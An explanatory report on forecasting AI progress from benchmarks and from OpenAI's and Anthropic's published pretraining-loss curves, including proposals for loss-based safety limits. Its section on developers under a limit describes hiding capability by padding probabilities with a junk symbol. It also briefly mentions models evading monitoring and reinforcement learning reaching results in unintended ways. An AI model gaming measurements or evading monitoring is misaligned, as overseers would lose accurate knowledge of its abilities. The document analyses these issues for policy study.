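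The method did support one successful forecast. When the best single run stood at 29%, Epoch projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. Burnham argued that this was believable because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once, so they could get most of the way to 70% by becoming more reliable. The same argument could not be made for a benchmark on which no model has ever solved a problem.

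### Forecasting a date instead of a score

A forecaster can also predict when a score will pass some threshold. This prediction is less sensitive to small errors in the estimated growth rate. In the quarterly example, suppose ability grows by 0.75 or 1.25 units a quarter instead of one. The score in the sixth quarter is then 22% or 78% instead of 50%, while the date at which it reaches 50% moves from five quarters after the start to 6.7 or 4. A range of dates also describes the uncertainty about a score near zero more accurately, since it can have a definite earliest date and a long tail of later ones.

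A market of this kind did fairly well on FrontierMath. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put their highest probability, 41%, on 2026, with 16% on 2025 and 26% on 2027. The score passed 80% in June 2026. Also in July 2025, traders on the same site expected a score of 55% by the end of that year, which was too high. One success is weak evidence, and this one depended on the corrections to the test, because 80% was probably unreachable before them.

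Asking forecasters both for the value at a given date and for the date of a given value can reveal disagreements that one question alone would miss. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach 8 hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. The public's answers imply that the horizon would double by the end of 2026 and then take about ten years to grow by a factor of 2.7. According to Todd, models had already reached 3 hours in April.

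## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves say about ability

The people who forecast FrontierMath scores did not know the models' losses, because frontier developers rarely publish them. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained further for users. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. Outsiders can now compare these losses with what well-known models can do. Loss tracks ability much less closely here than in Du and colleagues' experiments, where models with the same loss got about the same scores.

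### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured every model on the same private sample of its own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation with OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that the internal codebase is a very good test because it isn't public. A model therefore can't have memorised it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures.

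| Loss | What OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects |

GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.99, or 2.69, and the later model's loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.14. The typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 47%. This gain compounds with each token, so at these average losses, a 100-token stretch of code is about ten billion times as probable under the later model as under GPT-3.5.

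A loss of 0.693 would give a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a fair coin toss at each token. This loss is within the range where OpenAI expects the next large change, but its equivalence to a coin toss doesn't explain why new abilities should appear there.

### The case for a shared yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that accompanied the figures, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because an ideal encoding uses −log₂ p bits for a token that the model gives probability p. GPT-3.5's loss comes to 1.43 bits per token, and the later model's loss of 0.76 nats comes to 1.10 bits, so the later model could store the same code in 23% less space. On this view, loss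 tracks the source of a model's abilities, while benchmarks measure particular uses of them.

Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by loss and to use loss in shared safety standards. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

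Developers can forecast loss before a large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could tell in advance whether a planned model would cross a limit on loss. Such a limit would also account for better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss for this reason, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

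### The faster fall since early 2026

Ajeya Cotra and two colleagues at METR fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses against release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

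Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, but 2.7 years at the older one.

The older rate of 0.022 a year is an average over uneven progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as 3.6 years of progress at that rate. After that, the loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, and that the loss began falling again with GPT-5.3.

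In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the sudden change. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed pretraining, it could apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

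If that is right, the average slope over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 0.04 a year. At that rate, the loss would take about a year and a half to fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up on a backlog of pretraining advances. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. A developer with no backlog should show a smaller acceleration. But Anthropic's loss seems to have accelerated too, so a backlog at OpenAI is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI thinks a similar wave of pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027, and a second wave so soon would be hard to explain as catching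 up.

OpenAI's plot also can't show what drove the fall in loss, because its horizontal axis is time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That would help separate the effects of larger runs and better methods. It would also make the plot closer to a scaling law, which a forecaster could extend to a planned run.

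### Tokenizers, code and a small test set

Some of the plateau may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. If a newer model predicts the file exactly as well but splits it into 950 tokens, its loss per token is 0.96. A 5% drop in the number of tokens would hide more than two years of progress at the older rate. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes would avoid this.

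The philosopher Toby Ord has also asked whether the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. A small sample makes each loss less certain, but it affects comparisons between models less, because all of them predict the same text and an unusually difficult file raises every model's loss.

Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov of the AI safety group Aether tested this by measuring the losses of models with public weights on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. This weakens the objection, but it is indirect evidence about OpenAI's models, whose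 training data may have changed more.

### Near-equal loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers then train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful outputs, and Kaplan notes that a base model's loss does not depend on this stage.

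oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures that Kaplan uses to show how much the loss can miss. AECI is Anthropic's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss only 0.002 lower. To see how large that gap is, suppose an AECI point equals a point on Epoch AI's index, which also puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The curve that Epoch fitted for ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles, would then predict a score of about 2% for GPT-4o and 68% for o3. GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss of the four, would score about 15%.

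Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

These examples come from the period when developers introduced reasoning models, so they show the gap at its widest. Pretraining still matters. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both conventional models, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher with a loss 0.028 lower, though some of that gain may also have come from better further training.

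The loss and the capability indices also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time. In early 2026 the loss started to fall much faster, but METR found no matching change in Epoch's index or its own index.

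The dates differ between developers too. A later analysis in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which would mean that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, knowing when a developer started such training would have helped a forecaster more than knowing its models' loss.

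The relation between loss and ability carries over poorly from one period to another, as a rough calculation shows. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, each 0.01 reduction in loss came with a gain of 3.6 points on the index. At METR's rate for 2026, that would mean about 56 points a year, more than three times Epoch's long-run estimate of 16.6 for the frontier. One pair of models is a weak basis for a rate, but a gap this large suggests either that equal reductions in loss no longer bring equal gains on the index, or that progress after pretraining slowed while pretraining sped up.

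METR proposed an explanation in a December 5 note, which it describes as less carefully reviewed than its research reports. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well may do much better on benchmarks even if its loss barely changes. According to METR, the balance between loss and this skill has varied among OpenAI's models, and the capability indices reflect both because models can write as much as they need during testing. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity, so loss cannot measure this kind of progress.

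### Progress at a fixed perplexity

If capability can rise without any change in loss, a limit on loss would slow progress less than it seems to. Ivanov tried to measure by how much, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula of this form:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The loss comes from the base model and is adjusted so that the tokenizer does not affect it, while the score on Epoch's index comes from the finished model. The constant c, which estimates how fast scores rise among models with the same loss, is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the rise at equal loss is 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%).

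At these rates, if regulators froze perplexity for two years, the best open-weight score would rise by about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that limiting perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also applies to closed models, and adds that this may still be better than doing nothing. The effect could be smaller because developers would have a reason to move staff and compute into other kinds of training.

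The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, so loss and release date together account for most of the differences between these models. But release date reflects any improvement that came with time, including better reinforcement learning and training on the outputs of stronger closed models. Training on those outputs would help less if a limit also held back the closed models.

OpenAI's history suggests that progress at a fixed loss can be much faster than Ivanov's average. Its models gained 22 AECI points in the 11 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), with almost no change in loss. That is faster than Epoch's estimate for the whole frontier. This pace was probably exceptional, because OpenAI was applying a powerful new method for the first time. But a limit on loss would give every developer a strong reason to look for the next such method.

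### What developers would do under a limit

A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's test, if set in 2023, would have allowed o1 and o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, which scores lower than both on Anthropic's index.

Developers could also change their losses without changing what their models can do. oaoage reports Kaplan's warning that the loss can depend on how developers organise training and format the evaluation. When developers compete for the lowest loss, cheating is fairly hard, because a model has to predict the text well or have seen it before. If there were a limit on how low the loss could go, developers would want a high loss, which is easy to get by making the model predict badly.

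Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. A company could hide a model's ability more subtly by multiplying all its probabilities by 0.9 and giving the remaining 10% to a meaningless symbol. This raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, so a loss of 0.76 would become 0.865. The company could recover the original predictions by deleting the symbol whenever it used the model. At METR's rate for 2026, this would hide about eight months of progress.

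An auditor with access to the model could catch this trick, but would have more trouble policing choices with an innocent explanation, such as using less code in pretraining and adding it back in a later stage.

Kaplan also worries that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results rather than for predicting text, and the model may get them in ways its developers did not intend. A limit could therefore slow overall progress while increasing the share that comes from the riskier method. It is uncertain how much riskier reinforcement learning is, and oaoage notes that Anthropic calls its evidence preliminary and circumstantial.

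Kaplan would rather track several quantities, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to what a limit is supposed to control, but they are harder to forecast before a training run, and the capability indices have no natural unit. Pachocki's proposal already allows for measurements besides loss, so in practice the two disagree about how much to rely on loss.

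### The older dispute over smooth trends

In 2021, five years before OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about what smooth trends can forecast. Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI risk, was responding to *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano expected AI's effects to build up gradually, while Yudkowsky expected important changes to arrive abruptly.

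In the comments on their discussion, one person had plotted the loss of successive models on Penn Treebank, an old test collection of newspaper text, and found that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend. Another objected that the trend didn't explain what made GPT-3 interesting. A loss of 0.80 bits per character doesn't explain why a model at that level is useful while one at 0.90 mostly isn't. The same commenter asked at what loss a model would be able to hack computers and which ability would emerge next, and people who extrapolated the loss had no answers.

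Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone could in principle use a smooth trend to predict abrupt changes, but only if they had already watched AI develop on other planets and knew where on the curve each change occurred. Christiano replied that people who expect gradual change can make predictions about benchmarks, revenue and jobs, and asked what other measurable quantity Yudkowsky would prefer.

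Other commenters defended the loss itself, pointing out that researchers study how perplexity relates to specific tasks, and that perplexity had a nearly linear relation to human ratings of one of Google's chatbots. One compared it to transistor density on chips. People could not use that trend to predict the density at which the iPhone would appear, but they could use it to predict more change of a similar size.

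When OpenAI published its curve in 2026, Yudkowsky returned to the argument. Mowshowitz quotes his response that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the vertical axis each capability would fall.

This seems to be true of OpenAI's curve. No known forecast placed new mathematical results at a loss of 0.76, and the experts who gave a 10% chance to a Millennium Prize solution by 2027 clearly did not expect them. But outsiders could not have made such a forecast, because the test data and the losses were private until that week. The remark would also be too strong as a claim about abilities in general. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 is a counterexample, though it covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve.

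The comparison with transistors has been less accurate. It implies that models should improve little when the loss is flat. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss barely changed while its models went from ordinary chatbots to systems that solved research-level mathematics problems.

Christiano's position does better because it did not depend on loss alone. Epoch's index shows two fairly steady stretches with one change of pace and no sudden leap. But if Epoch's 16.6 points a year describes the faster stretch, someone who extended the older, slower trend from April 2024 would have been about 16 points too low after two years, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. Extending the loss trend would have been worse, since it implied almost no progress.

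One of the 2021 comments suggests that the overall loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate S-shaped improvements, which would explain how abilities can appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a model acquires 1,000 skills at different times and each lowers the average loss by 0.0002, the loss falls smoothly by 0.2 in total. The curve then shows roughly how many skills the model has acquired, but the effect of each one is too small to see. Baherwani and colleagues' results for small models are consistent with this explanation, but it is unknown whether it also applies to models of GPT-6's size.

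A forecaster may need evidence about the particular skill as well as the loss. Pachocki's statement about 0.68 to 0.70 names a loss level in advance, which Yudkowsky says nobody had done, but it doesn't specify a skill, and "transformative capabilities" could describe almost any impressive result. To make the statement a test of what loss can predict, OpenAI would have to name a benchmark on which its current models still do badly and the score it expects at a loss of 0.70.
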